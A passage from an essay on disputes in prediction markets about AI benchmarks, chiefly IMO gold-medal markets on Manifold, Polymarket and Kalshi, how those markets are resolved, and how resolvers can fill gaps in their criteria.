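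Other biology disputes, such as the one over the Metaculus question about a "High" score on CBRN, have concerned developers' danger levels. Access to restricted models has also been disputed. In spring 2026, Polymarket had a market on whether Anthropic would give the US government access to Claude Mythos. Orrery, a site that tracks such markets, showed an active dispute over the resolution even while traders were paying 99 cents for a share that would pay a dollar if the answer was yes.

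Biology markets have produced few detailed arguments about unreleased models, scaffolds or repeated attempts, unlike mathematics markets, where there are many because several sites asked about the same IMO gold medal in different words.

The markets differed most clearly on unreleased models. Manifold's market on publicly accessible models resolved to no on 29 July 2025, days after the announcements by OpenAI and Google. Polymarket's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* required confirmation from the IMO Grand Challenge or a separate prize competition, the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad. Some traders paid 99.9 cents for a no, presumably because they expected neither body to certify a win by the deadline. On Kalshi, an American exchange for bets on events, *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* also relied on the Grand Challenge's committee, together with the company XTX Markets. The titles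 gave no sign of how much depended on the source used to resolve each market.

The dispute over scaffolds began when a trader cited a paper in which an already public model solved enough problems for gold. The creator of the Manifold market refused to count it because the researchers had given the model hints and sampled one solution 20 times. He relied on MathArena, an independent evaluation in which no public model came close to gold. He also offered to refund people who had bet on yes, at twice what they would have won, if the same prompting method worked for these models on the next year's problems. This was a fair test of whether the scaffold contained the answers, but he devised it only after the market had closed.

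Traders in Manifold's market *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* argued about the same paper. The criterion set a date for the model but not for the scaffold. The model had been public before the contest, but the scaffold had not, and one trader, who admitted that he was "not a disinterested party", thought this should disqualify it.

Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* had much stricter rules, with the students' time limits, no internet access and a one-month deadline for reporting. But the rules didn't specify the number of attempts, so they couldn't settle a reasonable disagreement between two traders. One argued that the AI should get a single try, as the students do. The other replied that even a billion tries would be fine if a computer could check the proofs.

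Developers' own claims also needed checking. *OpenAI’s gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, a blog post, points out that OpenAI gave few details about its result and that somebody independent needed to verify it. The market on previously published models had a good rule for this. It counted only results claimed by 1 September, but Manifold would extend the market if independent verification of a claim was still under way.

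### Who decides, and when to clarify

On Manifold, the person who creates a market usually resolves it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes how the two largest real-money sites resolve theirs. At Kalshi, a staff member decides whether the event meets the criteria. Polymarket leaves disputes to holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, who stake their coins on an answer. Those on the losing side forfeit coins to the winners, so each voter wants to be in the majority. The true answer is usually the easiest for strangers to converge on, so the system mostly works.

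This kind of vote can fail when few people are watching. In 2025, Polymarket had a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States. Holders of yes shares pushed for a vote when Polymarket's staff were out of the office. An employee recommended no two minutes before the vote closed, too late to change the result, and Polymarket then switched its recommendation to yes. A specialised question about VCT answer formats would attract even fewer informed voters, so a named resolver who understands the test is a better choice.

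A named source can also be wrong when a question is resolved. Kalshi once resolved a market on the size of the Oscars audience using the first figures in the New York Times, and kept that resolution when the newspaper published higher ones the next day. A Polymarket market resolved to yes after a respected map of the war in Ukraine briefly and wrongly showed that Russia had captured a town. The map's publisher later said the change was unapproved. AI scores can be wrong in the same way. xAI first reported a score of 60% for Grok 4 on the VCT and later reported 55%. The finished criterion allows 14 days for objections, which would give a tester time to correct an obvious mistake before the decision became final.

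Such disputes are a small share of all markets. Astral Codex Ten estimates that about a thousand markets resolve each month on Polymarket and closer to five thousand on Kalshi. It also argues that no set of rules can cover every case. But disputes recur in the largest markets. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Iran Bets Draw Fresh Dispute and Insider Scrutiny* (2026) reports one over a ceasefire between the United States and Iran, on which people had traded more than $170 million. Neither source gives a dispute rate, so the 8% annulment rate on Metaculus is still the best available guide to how often questions fail.

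Even a carefully drafted criterion will leave some gaps, so the resolver needs a rule for filling them. The market based on the bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky had no such rule. It would resolve to yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Early in 2025, two traders disagreed about whether a new model could still win by solving the 2024 problems. Both quoted the market's description, and one bet 10,000 units of play money on no before Christiano wrote that he would judge only by the 2025 contest. Other traders still worried about when a model counts as "made", since a company could keep training it after the contest and claim an earlier date. Manifold had already closed a cash-prize version of this market because the criteria were "not really good enough".

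Christiano's answer was useful because he gave it about half a year before the contest, when nobody knew whom it would favour. A resolver should likewise answer questions about the wording promptly, post every answer beside the criterion with its date, and notify everyone who has already made a forecast. If a gap appears only after a model has received a contested score, the resolver has to choose a reading that will decide who wins. Two people with no stake in the question should then apply the criterion without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their reading should stand; otherwise, the resolver should annul the question.
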